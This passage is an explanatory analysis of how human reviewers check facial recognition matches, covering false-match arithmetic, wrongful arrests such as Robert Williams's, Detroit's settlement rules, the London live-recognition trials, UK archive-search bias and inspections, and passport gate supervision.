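The four algorithms in the experiment were about equally accurate, but reviewers found some algorithms' mistakes harder to catch. Judging by d′ and c, reviewers in the strictest band accepted about 17 percent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 percent from another and 29 percent from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues therefore recommend that agencies buying software consider how well people can catch its errors. The recommendation is good, but this experiment is too small to rank the products. It had many reviewers, but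 each algorithm contributed just three pairs of strangers to each band, and some pairs appeared under two algorithms. A single pair of near-doubles could therefore account for much of the difference.

For the same reason, the 21 percent is based on only nine different pairs. The researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band, which makes the figure pessimistic for that band. But they drew the pairs from about 2,000 people, after removing twins. A police database with millions of faces would contain closer lookalikes, including siblings.

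### How many false candidates a large database produces

Suppose police search a database of one million faces for a man who isn't in it. They use a threshold at which the software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of strangers, a setting at which, as Barragan and colleagues note, evaluators often test commercial algorithms. The search compares his picture with a million strangers, so the expected number of false candidates is

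1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

With an average of one false match per search for someone who isn't on file, some searches would return nobody and others two or three people. If the comparisons are independent, about 63 percent of these searches would return at least one false candidate (1 − e⁻¹). The same error rate sounds negligible for a passport gate because the gate makes only one comparison per traveller.

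If a reviewer checks each candidate and wrongly accepts 21 percent of the innocent ones, as Edakoth's volunteers did in the strictest band, a thousand such searches would return about 1,000 innocent people, and the reviewer would reject about 790 and accept about 210. The table shows the results for databases of other sizes at the same threshold.

| Faces in the database | Average number of false candidates per search | Searches with at least one false candidate | Searches in which the reviewer accepts at least one |
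|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 19% |
| 10 million | 10 | almost 100% | 88% |

The review prevents most of the wrong matches in the first two rows. In the third row, it protects almost no one, because the reviewer has to judge all ten look-alikes correctly.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. The reviewer in the example judges each face separately, while a real one compares the candidates with each other and would normally name only one. The volunteers had no training, and examiners would probably reject more of the false candidates. But the volunteers had sharp, posed photographs and saw no score or ranking. The pairs they judged also fell just short of the one-in-a-million threshold, so the false candidates in the example would look at least as similar, and probably more. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse on such faces.

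The false match rate is also an average, so it hides differences between groups, such as the British police software's higher error rate for Black women. In a search without a threshold, the reviewer would get a full list of strangers every time, though most would be easier to dismiss than the one in the example.

An agency whose database grows can keep the number of false candidates steady by raising the threshold, but those that remain will be harder to reject. On average, a search of 1,000 faces at a false match rate of one in 1,000 returns one false candidate, as does a search of 100,000 faces at a rate of one in 100,000. Going by Edakoth's results, a reviewer would wrongly accept that candidate about 9 percent of the time with the small database and 21 percent with the large one. Nothing on the reviewer's screen would show that the task had become harder.

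## Wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States

When a reviewer picks the wrong face from a candidate list, the choice goes to a detective as a lead, and the detective should find other evidence before making an arrest. In the best-known American case, the other evidence came from a witness who looked at the same face and agreed with the reviewer.

### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

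In October 2018, a man stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A camera filmed him, and a security contractor later reviewed the recording and gave it to the police. The still used as the probe image was grainy, so it was weak evidence of what the man's face looked like. But the police also had the rest of the recording, and anyone who had been in the shop might have remembered his height, build or voice.

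The Michigan State Police ran the search. The software returned 243 faces, and an examiner picked the ninth. This was Robert Williams's driver's licence photograph, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The examiner could have stopped the error by reporting that no face on the list was a convincing match.

Automation bias is a poor explanation for this choice. The software had ranked eight other people as more similar to the thief, so the examiner wasn't just accepting its top answer. The examiner may have assumed that the thief was somewhere on the list, but a blurred still and 243 similar faces explain the mistake at least as well. In the Maryland label experiment by Howard and colleagues, the labels shifted the volunteers' answers only modestly. Two ACLU of Massachusetts staff members, writing on Privacy SOS, overstate this result when they cite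 it as evidence that a face match can make police believe Williams committed the theft "even if their own eyes show he didn't."

The report that reached Detroit carried a warning that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. The detective did not ask where Williams was on the evening of the theft, when he was driving home from work and had posted a video from his car. Instead, the detective showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to the security contractor, who picked Williams. She had watched the recording but had never seen the thief in person.

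A supervisor could have refused to allow that line-up. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, writes in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the city had no policy on face recognition or training in its dangers at the time.

The detective then applied for an arrest warrant. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the application misled the magistrate into approving it by leaving out necessary facts. If so, the magistrate would have had difficulty stopping the error, because a magistrate can only weigh what the application contains. The city settled without admitting liability, so the allegation never went to trial.

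Police arrested Williams at his home in January 2020, more than a year after the theft, and held him for about 30 hours. When officers showed him a still from the shop, he held it beside his face to make the point that he was a different man, and one of them told him that the computer must have gotten it wrong.

The software had ranked Williams ninth. An examiner chose him from the list, a contractor chose him from the line-up and a detective asked for the warrant, yet the officer spoke as if the software had made the identification. The remark suggests that the police gave the match more weight than it deserved, which is the attitude behind automation bias, but it is a single remark made after the arrest. The record contains much stronger evidence of a simpler failing, which is that the police didn't check where Williams had been, although they had more than a year to do so.

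### How a line-up repeats the computer's mistake

In an ordinary line-up, the police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, perhaps because a neighbour saw his car outside the shop. If he is innocent, he probably looks no more like the thief than the others do, so a witness who picks him adds new evidence to the case.

A face search removes that protection because it picks out a suspect who looks like the thief. The police choose the other five people in the line-up, called fillers, to fit a general description such as "heavily built man in his forties". An honest witness with a good memory may pick the suspect because he looks the most like the thief of the six. Williams's lawyer Phil Mayor told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that the police had in effect "used a computer to create a rigged lineup".

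A hypothetical example shows how a face search can make a line-up less reliable. Suppose detectives hold 200 line-ups, the suspect is guilty in half of them, and witnesses pick 60 of the 100 guilty suspects. If the innocent suspects don't especially resemble the culprits, witnesses might pick five of them, and about 92 percent of the suspects picked would be guilty. If the innocent suspects came from a face search, which looks for people who resemble the culprit, witnesses might pick 40 of them. A pick would then raise the probability of guilt only from 50 to 60 percent, but a detective might well believe that it had settled the case.

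The line-up in Williams's case was even worse because the contractor had seen the thief only on the recording. She compared a photograph of Williams with her memory of that recording, and the examiner had already compared the photograph with a still from it. The detective treated these opinions about the same poor image as separate pieces of evidence.

A witness can make the same mistake without trusting a machine or even knowing about the search, so hiding the search result from the witness doesn't solve the problem. If the officer running the line-up doesn't know which person is the suspect, the officer can't give hints, but the witness may still pick the suspect because the suspect looks like the thief.

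If police fill the line-up with equally good look-alikes to make it fairer to the suspect, even a witness who remembers the real thief well might be unable to tell him from the others. The more reliable solution is to find evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face before showing that face to anyone.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit settled Williams's case for $300,000 in June 2024. The settlement terms, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), address almost every step that led to the arrest.

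| Step | Williams's case | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Theft from a shop | Police may search only for suspects in homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion |
| Choice of a face | An examiner picked the ninth of 243 | A second examiner and a supervisor must also sign |
| Line-up | The witness had seen only the recording | The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and a supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
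| Warrant | A face match and a line-up pick | Police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers |

The first rule alone would have required the police to reject the search for the watch thief. Under the fourth rule, a face match followed by a line-up is no longer enough for an arrest warrant.

The officer who runs a photo line-up must not know who the suspect is and must show the pictures one at a time. Officers must not tell the witness that they used face recognition. The witness records how confident they are, and the police normally film the procedure. The line-up must also not include an image that came from the face search. The requirement for independent evidence matters more, because a different photograph of the same man would still show a look-alike.

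The settlement also changes what detectives and prosecutors learn about a match. The report on each lead must include the original probe image and any edited version, and list problems such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It must also give the date of the candidate's photograph and the number and dates of any others of the same person in the database. If the police hold five photographs of a man and the search returned only the oldest, that is a reason to doubt the match. The report also includes a warning that any result will be false if the culprit has no photograph on file, which is more useful to a detective than being told that a match is "only a lead".

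Detroit had a year to train the detectives who use face recognition, and must keep the programme going for four years. The agreed syllabus covers how a search works, how image quality affects it, the new rules, and the software's lower accuracy for people with darker skin, but it includes no practice on cases where the software is wrong. In the Berlin control-room experiments, a warning alone did little to stop people overlooking a machine's failures, while experiencing failures helped. Detroit's rules may work better than its training, because an officer who still trusts a match too much can't hold a line-up based on it.

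The city also had to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which police obtained a lead from face recognition and then made an arrest or obtained a warrant. If police had no evidence beyond the match and a line-up identification, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The deadline was about the end of 2024. The audit's results don't appear to be public, and no published study seems to have measured whether the new rules prevented wrongful arrests.

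An absence of new wrongful arrests in Detroit would be weak evidence that the settlement's policies are working. The city had three known wrongful arrests after face searches, all of Black people, according to the ACLU of Michigan. If all three occurred during the six and a half years that the audit covers, and nothing had changed since, about 1.1 would be expected in the nearly two and a half years after the settlement, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none (e⁻¹·¹). The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the policies "best-in-the-nation", which may be true of the text but does not show how officers have applied it.

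According to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, Detroit had also begun to change its policies before the settlement, after its police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff. She was pregnant and the person who committed the crime had not been visibly pregnant, a difference anyone could notice without skill at comparing faces.

### Arrests in New York, Florida and Fargo

New York police made a similar mistake in April 2025, when they arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert) after a face search in a public lewdness case. He spent two days in custody. Williams told CBS New York that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6, in an interview quoted in The Chief's article *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

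A portrait in a police database doesn't reveal an eight-inch difference in height, so a reviewer comparing the two faces might have had no way to catch the mistake. The arresting officers could have caught it, because the difference was obvious in person, but they arrested him anyway. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, also says that prosecutors continued after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. This is consistent with confirmation bias, but prosecutors may also take time to verify an alibi they don't disbelieve. The case was eventually dismissed.

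The Florida case comes closer to automation bias. Police in Jacksonville Beach arrested a man named Dillon over a 2023 attempt to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away. The face recognition match was the key evidence police used against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. They later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined an ACLU lawsuit. The complaint alleges that officers "let an error-prone artificial intelligence system stand in for an investigation".

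Dillon's alibi contradicted the face recognition match, and the officers discounted it. Guilty people also invent alibis, so the officers had some reason to be sceptical. But police can often check whether a man was 300 miles away, for example through phone or payment records. Using the match to reject the alibi was a mistake, whether the officers did so because they trusted the software or because they were reluctant to do the work. The lawsuit may produce evidence about which it was.

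*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police who treated candidates from a search as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they should have investigated independently. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), a Georgetown Law report, describes an older Jacksonville case. Sheriff's officers who had taken part in an undercover drug sale arrested a man after a face search, and their only corroboration was that they had looked at the photograph the system presented as the most likely match. Those officers had met the seller, so their opinion was worth more than the contractor's in Detroit, but they were still looking at a single photograph that came with a recommendation.

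In another case, a Tennessee woman spent 108 days in jail because of a face match in Fargo, North Dakota, according to *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The length of her detention shows how much harm a wrong identification can do, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer deferred to the computer, misjudged two similar faces or failed to check an alibi.

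### "Only a lead"

Police departments say that a face match is a lead and that an arrest requires other evidence. Gothamist reports in *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition* that New York's police have called face recognition an "important tool" that helped close several "high-profile, violent cases". The police say they never use it as the sole cause for an arrest.

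The basic argument is reasonable. Detectives also act on anonymous tips, many of which are wrong, and a wrong tip does little harm if someone checks it before an arrest. A search can produce a name in a case that would otherwise have none. The number of crimes the searches solve is harder to establish. New York police made 2,878 arrests after face searches in the first five and a half years, according to *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, but an arrest doesn't show that the police found the right person, or that they needed the software to find that person.

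Officers often fell short of the principle when they followed up their leads. In one New York case, they put a man in a line-up solely because of a face search and arrested him when the witness picked him. In another, they texted a witness a single photograph with the words "Is this the guy…?" and made an arrest when the witness agreed. Police in Washington, D.C., also showed a witness one photograph, then applied for a warrant based on the match, the witness's answer and a social media post about a possible birthday.

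In each case, the police could truthfully say the match was not the sole cause of the arrest. New York's guide required "additional investigative steps" but did not specify how many, or how independent of the search they had to be, so an officer could count a text message as one. Calling a match "only a lead" is therefore a poor safeguard on its own.

The ACLU of Maryland wrote in a letter about police policy that in most known cases, police had received a warning with the false match and arrested an innocent person anyway. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to ban police use of the technology, concludes from a Washington Post investigation that officers "routinely ignore protocol" and immediately arrest the most likely match (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). The known cases show that this happens but can't show that it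 is routine, because cases in which a detective checked a lead and dropped it seldom attract attention.

Some errors begin with the image police submit to the software. In 2017, New York detectives searched with a blurred picture of a suspected beer thief and got no useful matches. They noticed that the man resembled the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with photographs of Harrelson, chose someone from the results and sent the name to the investigating officers, who made an arrest. Detectives also pasted other people's lips or eyes into images before searching. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* points out that the software can't distinguish the suspect's features from the borrowed ones, so it might give a high score based partly on someone else's face. A reviewer can catch this only by checking the original picture, which may be too poor to rule anyone out.

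### The 26,000 searches in New York

On 17 November 2026, the police inspector general at New York City's Department of Investigation released a report on police surveillance. News reports that month described gaps in the checking of about 26,000 face searches that New York police ran in 2025. According to The Chief, the inspector general found that the police largely complied with the city's surveillance disclosure law, but found weaknesses in training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition.

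Department policy requires a second team member to look at a match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that about 8,700 searches by the Intelligence Division, roughly a third, did not get a supervisor's review. The article attributes the 26,000 searches to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, but another CaraComp article, published five days earlier, attributes them to the Intelligence Division.

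The second attribution fits the numbers better, since 8,700 is almost exactly a third of 26,000. If it is correct, searches by the Facial Identification Section would have to be added, and the city's total would be higher than the headlines implied.

A missing review also doesn't show that a match was wrong. Many of these searches may have returned nobody worth pursuing, and a supervisor might have approved most of the rest. The figure does show that a safeguard in a written policy may not be applied in practice. CaraComp also reports that investigators, against department policy, used photographs of well-known people in place of photographs of suspects, much as detectives had used Harrelson's.

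### Why the known cases can't give an error rate

Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in New York over the past five years. At 26,000 searches a year, that would be one wrongful arrest for every 18,600 searches. If the police made about 520 arrests a year, the average in the early years, it would be one for every 370 arrests. Neither rate measures how often the police arrest the wrong person.

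The number of searches is uncertain because some take place outside the unit that normally runs them, or outside the police altogether. *Testimony by Jerome Greco, Digital Forensic Director of the Legal Aid Society* (citymeetings.nyc, 2025), given to the city council, describes a case in which the fire department used Clearview AI, a system that police policy prohibits. Not every search produces a lead, so calculating a rate of wrong leads would also require knowing how many searches produced a name and how many of those names were right. New York's police may no longer try to collect these figures. CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, a second-hand account of police records, reports that they stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 after finding the error rates too high.

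The number of wrongful arrests is even less certain, because an arrest can be linked to a face search only if the defendant learns about the search. Robert Williams learned about the one in his case only because officers mentioned the computer while questioning him. Massachusetts police had run at least hundreds of searches a year since 2006, but Privacy SOS reported in 2020 that the state public defender's office had received no notice of them in its clients' cases. Counts may also miss innocent people who plead guilty to minor offences to get out of jail.

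The existing counts don't agree. CaraComp cites an Innocence Project count of at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people, while CBS News puts the number of wrongful arrests at over a dozen. Legal Aid's seven cases come from New York alone. The high share of Black people among the known victims could arise because the software errs more often on Black faces, because police search for Black suspects more often, or because the databases hold a disproportionate number of Black people's photographs. There are too few cases to separate these explanations.

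The known cases also leave out successful checks. If a detective rules out a false match by calling the candidate's employer, there is no arrest, no lawsuit and probably no news story. Wrongful arrests therefore cannot show how often reviewers and detectives catch the software's mistakes. Detroit's police must now report weekly how many searches they ran and how many leads they obtained. Anyone trying to calculate how many of those leads were wrong would also need a record of what became of each one, including those the police dropped.

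## How British police check live alerts and archive searches

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six tests, which took place in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Pete Fussey, a sociologist then at the University of Essex, joined officers in the control room and on the street, followed the system's alerts one at a time, and recorded what happened after each one. His colleague Daragh Murray led the legal analysis.

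### From the camera to the street

When a face scored above the match threshold of 0.55, the control room received an alert with two pictures, one from the camera and one from the watchlist. An operator compared them and decided whether they probably showed the same person. If not, the police took no action. Otherwise, the operator radioed a description to officers nearby, who looked for the person and asked for proof of identity. Most people produced a document. Officers could also scan fingerprints, and if someone refused, they could arrest that person and check their identity at a police station.

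The street officer can check a person's identity more easily than the operator, who has two pictures and little time. The person stopped can show the officer a driving licence, for example. An operator who trusts the software too much may therefore cause a needless stop, but an innocent person is usually arrested only if the officer's check also fails.

The Data Protection Act 2018 generally forbids the police to make decisions that significantly affect someone based only on automated processing. This is one reason to have an operator review alerts, though the review has no effect if the operator approves every alert.

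### Fourteen wrong stops

The system produced 46 alerts in the six tests, and Fussey and Murray analysed 42. (One of those they left out had arrived before the street team was ready.)

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers judged that the faces didn't match | 16 |
| Officers accepted the match but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
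| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

Officers stopped 22 people, and 14 of them (64 percent) were the wrong person. Nobody established the identities of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected, so a few of them may have been on the watchlist. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, officers caught at most 53 percent of the false alerts (16 of at least 30).

Officers became much choosier as the tests went on, which the totals don't show. In the two Stratford tests, they accepted all five alerts they judged, sometimes immediately, and were wrong every time. They first rejected an alert almost halfway through the third test. In the last four tests, they rejected 16 of 37 alerts, and eight of the 17 people they stopped were the right ones.

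Difficult faces could explain some of those early mistakes, but probably not the whole run. If officers had even a 50 percent chance of rejecting each false alert, they would accept five in a row only about 3 percent of the time. The later improvement resembles the Berlin control-room experiments, where people checked more after they had seen the machine fail. But five alerts are very few, nearly five months passed between the second and third tests, and the police refined their methods as testing went on, so experience of false alerts may not have been the cause.

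### A "presumption to intervene"

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat a stop as the normal response to an alert. Their evidence is mostly about procedure.

The control room sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while operators were still debating whether the faces matched, because the person was walking away. But every time this happened, officers then tried to stop the person. Fussey and Murray suggest making it clearer whether a radio message is an instruction to watch someone or to stop them.

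At the second Romford test, street officers also saw the alerts on handheld devices, and on at least five occasions they made the final decision on whether to stop someone. They often overruled the control room when it had decided against a stop but never when it had decided to make one, so their second look at the pictures added stops without preventing any.

Suppose two officers each wrongly accept 30 percent of false alerts, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve a stop, 9 percent of false alerts lead to one (0.3²). If either officer's approval is enough, 51 percent do (1 − 0.7²), which is worse than the 30 percent when one officer decides alone.

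At every briefing Fussey attended, officers heard that a computer match was not enough to confirm an identity. As in the laboratory, this warning did not guarantee careful checking.

It is less clear that the officers were showing automation bias. An officer who sees a stop as an easy way to find out who somebody is will accept a weak match, and might do the same after a tip from a colleague. Time pressure also pushed them towards stopping people. Operators had little time to decide when the street team stood close to the cameras, but the team was more likely to lose the person when it stood further away. The observations don't show how far officers were deferring to the software, and how far they were acting in haste or taking a relaxed attitude to stops.

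Officers couldn't catch some mistakes by comparing faces. Police had assembled the watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. The software could correctly recognise someone listed as wanted for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested some of these people for lesser offences that probably wouldn't have put them on the watchlist.

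The tests provide little evidence about omission errors, since nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without causing an alert. Officers also stopped people without an alert. At the first Romford test, one officer noticed a person hiding their face from the cameras, checked them with a handheld device and found that they were wanted for a serious offence. But officers also treated people as suspects when they simply wanted to avoid the cameras. They photographed one man who had done so, found no match, and fined him £90 after a confrontation whose details are disputed.

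### Why fewer false alerts don't show better checking

Live recognition now makes far fewer mistakes. Only 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, according to POST. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group that opposes the cameras, says they scanned more than three million people in London over a year, so there was roughly one false alert per 300,000 people.

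The force later tried remotely monitored cameras in Croydon, with officers on the street to make stops. It announced one false alert among almost half a million faces, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that it had not released the full evaluation. Police in South Wales told Computer Weekly that they had had no false alerts for several years.

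This is a real gain for the public. Ten false alerts can't lead to more than ten mistaken stops, and the 2018–19 tests produced 14 in six deployments. (The rise in the threshold from 0.55 to 0.6 may have contributed, but scores from different versions of the software aren't necessarily comparable.)

The software makes a false alert before an operator looks at it, so the number of false alerts doesn't measure how well operators check them. An operator who approved all 2,077 alerts without looking at the pictures would have been right 99.5 percent of the time. Judging the operators would require knowing how many of the ten false alerts they rejected, and how many of the 2,067 true ones. Even then, ten false alerts are too few for a precise estimate. If operators had caught five of them, their true rate of catching false alerts could plausibly be anywhere between about 19 and 81 percent. The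 results would also depend on how the police classify alerts for people they never manage to stop, as happened four times in the earlier tests.

Better software may make the operator's check weaker. If only about one alert in 208 is false, an operator might go weeks without seeing a false one, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. In South Wales, an operator could have worked for years without a real mistake to learn from. The remaining false alerts are also likely to involve people who look very alike.

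London's figures may not apply elsewhere. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live face recognition, according to POST. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, reported in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police had paused its deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

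### Shaun Thompson's stop

Police in central London stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a live facial recognition camera wrongly matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

An operator may have little chance of telling two brothers apart from a street camera's picture, so accepting this alert doesn't show that anyone trusted the computer too much. The street officers were in a better position, because brothers who look alike still have different first names and dates of birth. Continuing to doubt a man after he had produced good proof of his identity would count as over-reliance.

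Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court over its policy on live facial recognition. The court had to decide whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). The police won on both grounds. The judgment is dated 21 April 2026 (High Court, 2026, *Press Summary*). Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that day that the decision was "set to be appealed".

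In 2019, Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the London tests unlawful, partly because the police had published no clear guidance online. In 2026, the court considered a different policy, from 2024.

Page argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The judges did not have to decide how well operators check alerts. Operators could approve every alert even under a policy that states clearly where police may put cameras and whom they may look for. The ruling therefore neither supports nor undermines the claim that human review protects people like Thompson.

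### How an archive match reaches an investigator

A retrospective search takes place after the event, so there is more time to check a match than with a live alert. A trained operator searches the Police National Database, which POST says holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and checks any match before the investigator receives it.

The operator should judge whether two pictures show the same face, and the investigator should then find out whether the matched person committed the crime. That requires evidence other than the face, such as phone records or a work rota, because comparing the pictures again only repeats the operator's check.

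That second job matters more in archive searches than in live recognition. A passer-by who is wrongly matched can often clear up the mistake on the spot by showing identification. An innocent person picked out by an archive search may not learn of it until officers arrive to arrest them. A driving licence won't help, because the police already know who the person is and have wrongly linked them to the crime.

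UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent (about 215,600) returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures that CaraComp cites. The percentage doesn't show how many of the possible matches were right.

### The database's errors and the police reply

The National Physical Laboratory found that the database's software made more mistakes for some groups than for others, a finding made public in December 2025. The gap was widest for Black women. When the person was not on file, the software returned a wrong face in 9.9 percent of searches for Black women, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men.

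Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. In ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, the deputy information commissioner, said the regulator had heard about it only the week before. She called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports that police leaders were confident their existing training and procedures protected the public from bias in the Cognitec software. The Home Office also asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, to examine the matter.

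The reply is plausible up to a point, because a wrong match harms nobody if an operator rejects it. But operators would have to be very good to remove the difference between groups. If they rejected 80 percent of wrong matches, whoever the person was, the share of searches that end in a wrong match would fall from 9.9 to about 2 percent for Black women and from 0.4 to 0.08 percent for Black men. Far fewer people would be at risk, but the rate for Black women would still be about 25 times the rate for Black men.

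Operators would have to reject 96 percent of the false matches to bring Black women's rate down to 0.4 percent, the rate Black men face with no review. In tests by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers working with good photographs rejected between 79 and 91 percent of false matches. Trained operators may do better, but they would be working with stills from security cameras. If they are also worse at comparing faces of another race, as people tend to be, their review could widen the gap.

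New software would help, though it might not close the gap completely. CaraComp cites figures from the Federation of American Scientists that the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. These groups are at opposite extremes, and both rates could be very low, but even a low rate can still produce wrong matches in a search of 16.5 million records.

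The investigator's enquiries are therefore the stronger part of the police's case. A work rota is just as useful for clearing a Black woman as a white man, however badly the software matches her face. If investigators always looked for such evidence before acting, a biased algorithm would still send them to the wrong people more often, but few of those people would be detained.

### What the inspectors found

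In November 2026, the police inspectorate HMICFRS published its findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR). It reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" or that they needed to make further enquiries before taking action. Others didn't always make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage.

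This is hard to reconcile with the confidence police expressed in December 2025. Some investigators didn't know the distinction between intelligence and evidence, which is about the most basic thing they need to know about a face match. Whatever training they had received did not protect the people they were investigating.

The cases in which officers relied too heavily on the results come closest to automation bias, and the inspectors found only a few. Some of the other problems have different causes. An investigator who thinks a match counts as evidence misunderstands the rules, which a short briefing could correct. An investigator with too many cases may skip enquiries wherever the lead came from.

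Even if an inspection finds only a few cases of officers relying too heavily on a search result, there could be many nationally. At a hypothetical rate of one in every 1,000 searches that returned a possible match, there would be about 216 cases a year. However, the inspectors' wording is consistent with most investigators making proper checks, and the published accounts of the inspection don't include a figure for wrongful arrests.

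An investigator may also be deferring to a colleague more than to a computer, since an operator has already approved the match. In the Maryland experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels swayed people about equally whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person. The operator can also pass on a doubtful match expecting the investigator to look into it, and the investigator can then act on it assuming the operator already has.

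Choudhury's arrest by Thames Valley Police shows why the distinction between the two jobs matters. The force defended itself by saying that officers had assessed the images themselves. Looking at the images again may catch an obvious mistake, but it isn't the corroboration the inspectors wanted, because a man who resembles the suspect will still resemble him the second time.

Inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces. A poor probe image makes the software less reliable and gives the operator less to compare. Volunteers who judged masked faces relied more on the computer's label, so operators might also defer more to the software when a poor image has made it less reliable. Rejecting poor images before the search would prevent this more reliably than asking operators to be careful afterwards.

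According to CaraComp, police also didn't always log their use of the system, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. A supervisor would then be unable to check whether the investigator had made enough enquiries.

Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it "alarming" that officers treated results as evidence rather than as a probability score. Her worry is reasonable, but a similarity score isn't a probability. Seven years after the London tests, Fussey said the inspection gave examples of investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value.

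The inspectors also found no comprehensive statutory framework for the technology, which makes it harder for forces to understand what safeguards the public needs. A week earlier, the government had announced new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office audited five forces and published its conclusions in August 2026. It found that compliance with data protection law was mixed and called for clear senior oversight of the staff who use face recognition, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Keaney said there was some good practice but that "significant improvements are still needed".

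These audits don't measure the reviewers' skill. A force with perfect records could still have operators who accept every lookalike, and poor paperwork doesn't mean the operators are bad at their job. Oversight can still help indirectly, because a senior officer who is responsible for the system has a reason to ask whether investigators know what a match means. The inspectors' findings suggest that in some forces nobody had asked this.

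Police forces complied better when using live recognition than when searching archives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. One likely reason is that live deployments are planned, with a briefing beforehand and campaigners watching. Archive searches are routine requests made by thousands of investigators, and a person wrongly picked out by a search may never know about it.

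## Passport gates and immigration officers' phone searches

Border officers have much less time to check each face than the investigators who receive archive matches. At airports, one officer at a control station watches several automated passport gates at once.

### What the officer at the gates does

Frontex, the European Union's border agency, calls the officer who supervises automated passport gates the operator. According to its *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*, the operator monitors a screen, responds to alerts, decides what to do about travellers whom a gate rejects, and watches the queue for suspicious behaviour. A colleague on the floor helps people who get stuck and questions those who may need a closer check. European border law requires human supervision whenever the gates are open.

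The list of tasks doesn't include comparing accepted travellers' faces with their passport photos. An operator could notice that a traveller doesn't match the photo, but the gate alerts the operator only when something fails. Missing an impostor the gate has accepted would therefore be an omission error.

In field tests, one officer could typically supervise three to ten gates. Frontex advises a maximum of seven for arrivals and ten for departures, and the average in 2015 was about five. If each of five gates took a new traveller every 20 seconds, a new pair of faces would appear every four seconds, and an officer who tried to compare them all would have no time for anything else. The guidelines suggest that agencies could give each officer more gates by simplifying the display, as long as it keeps the information that border control needs. That would make the job less tiring, but it could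 also leave the officer with less information when an impostor gets through.

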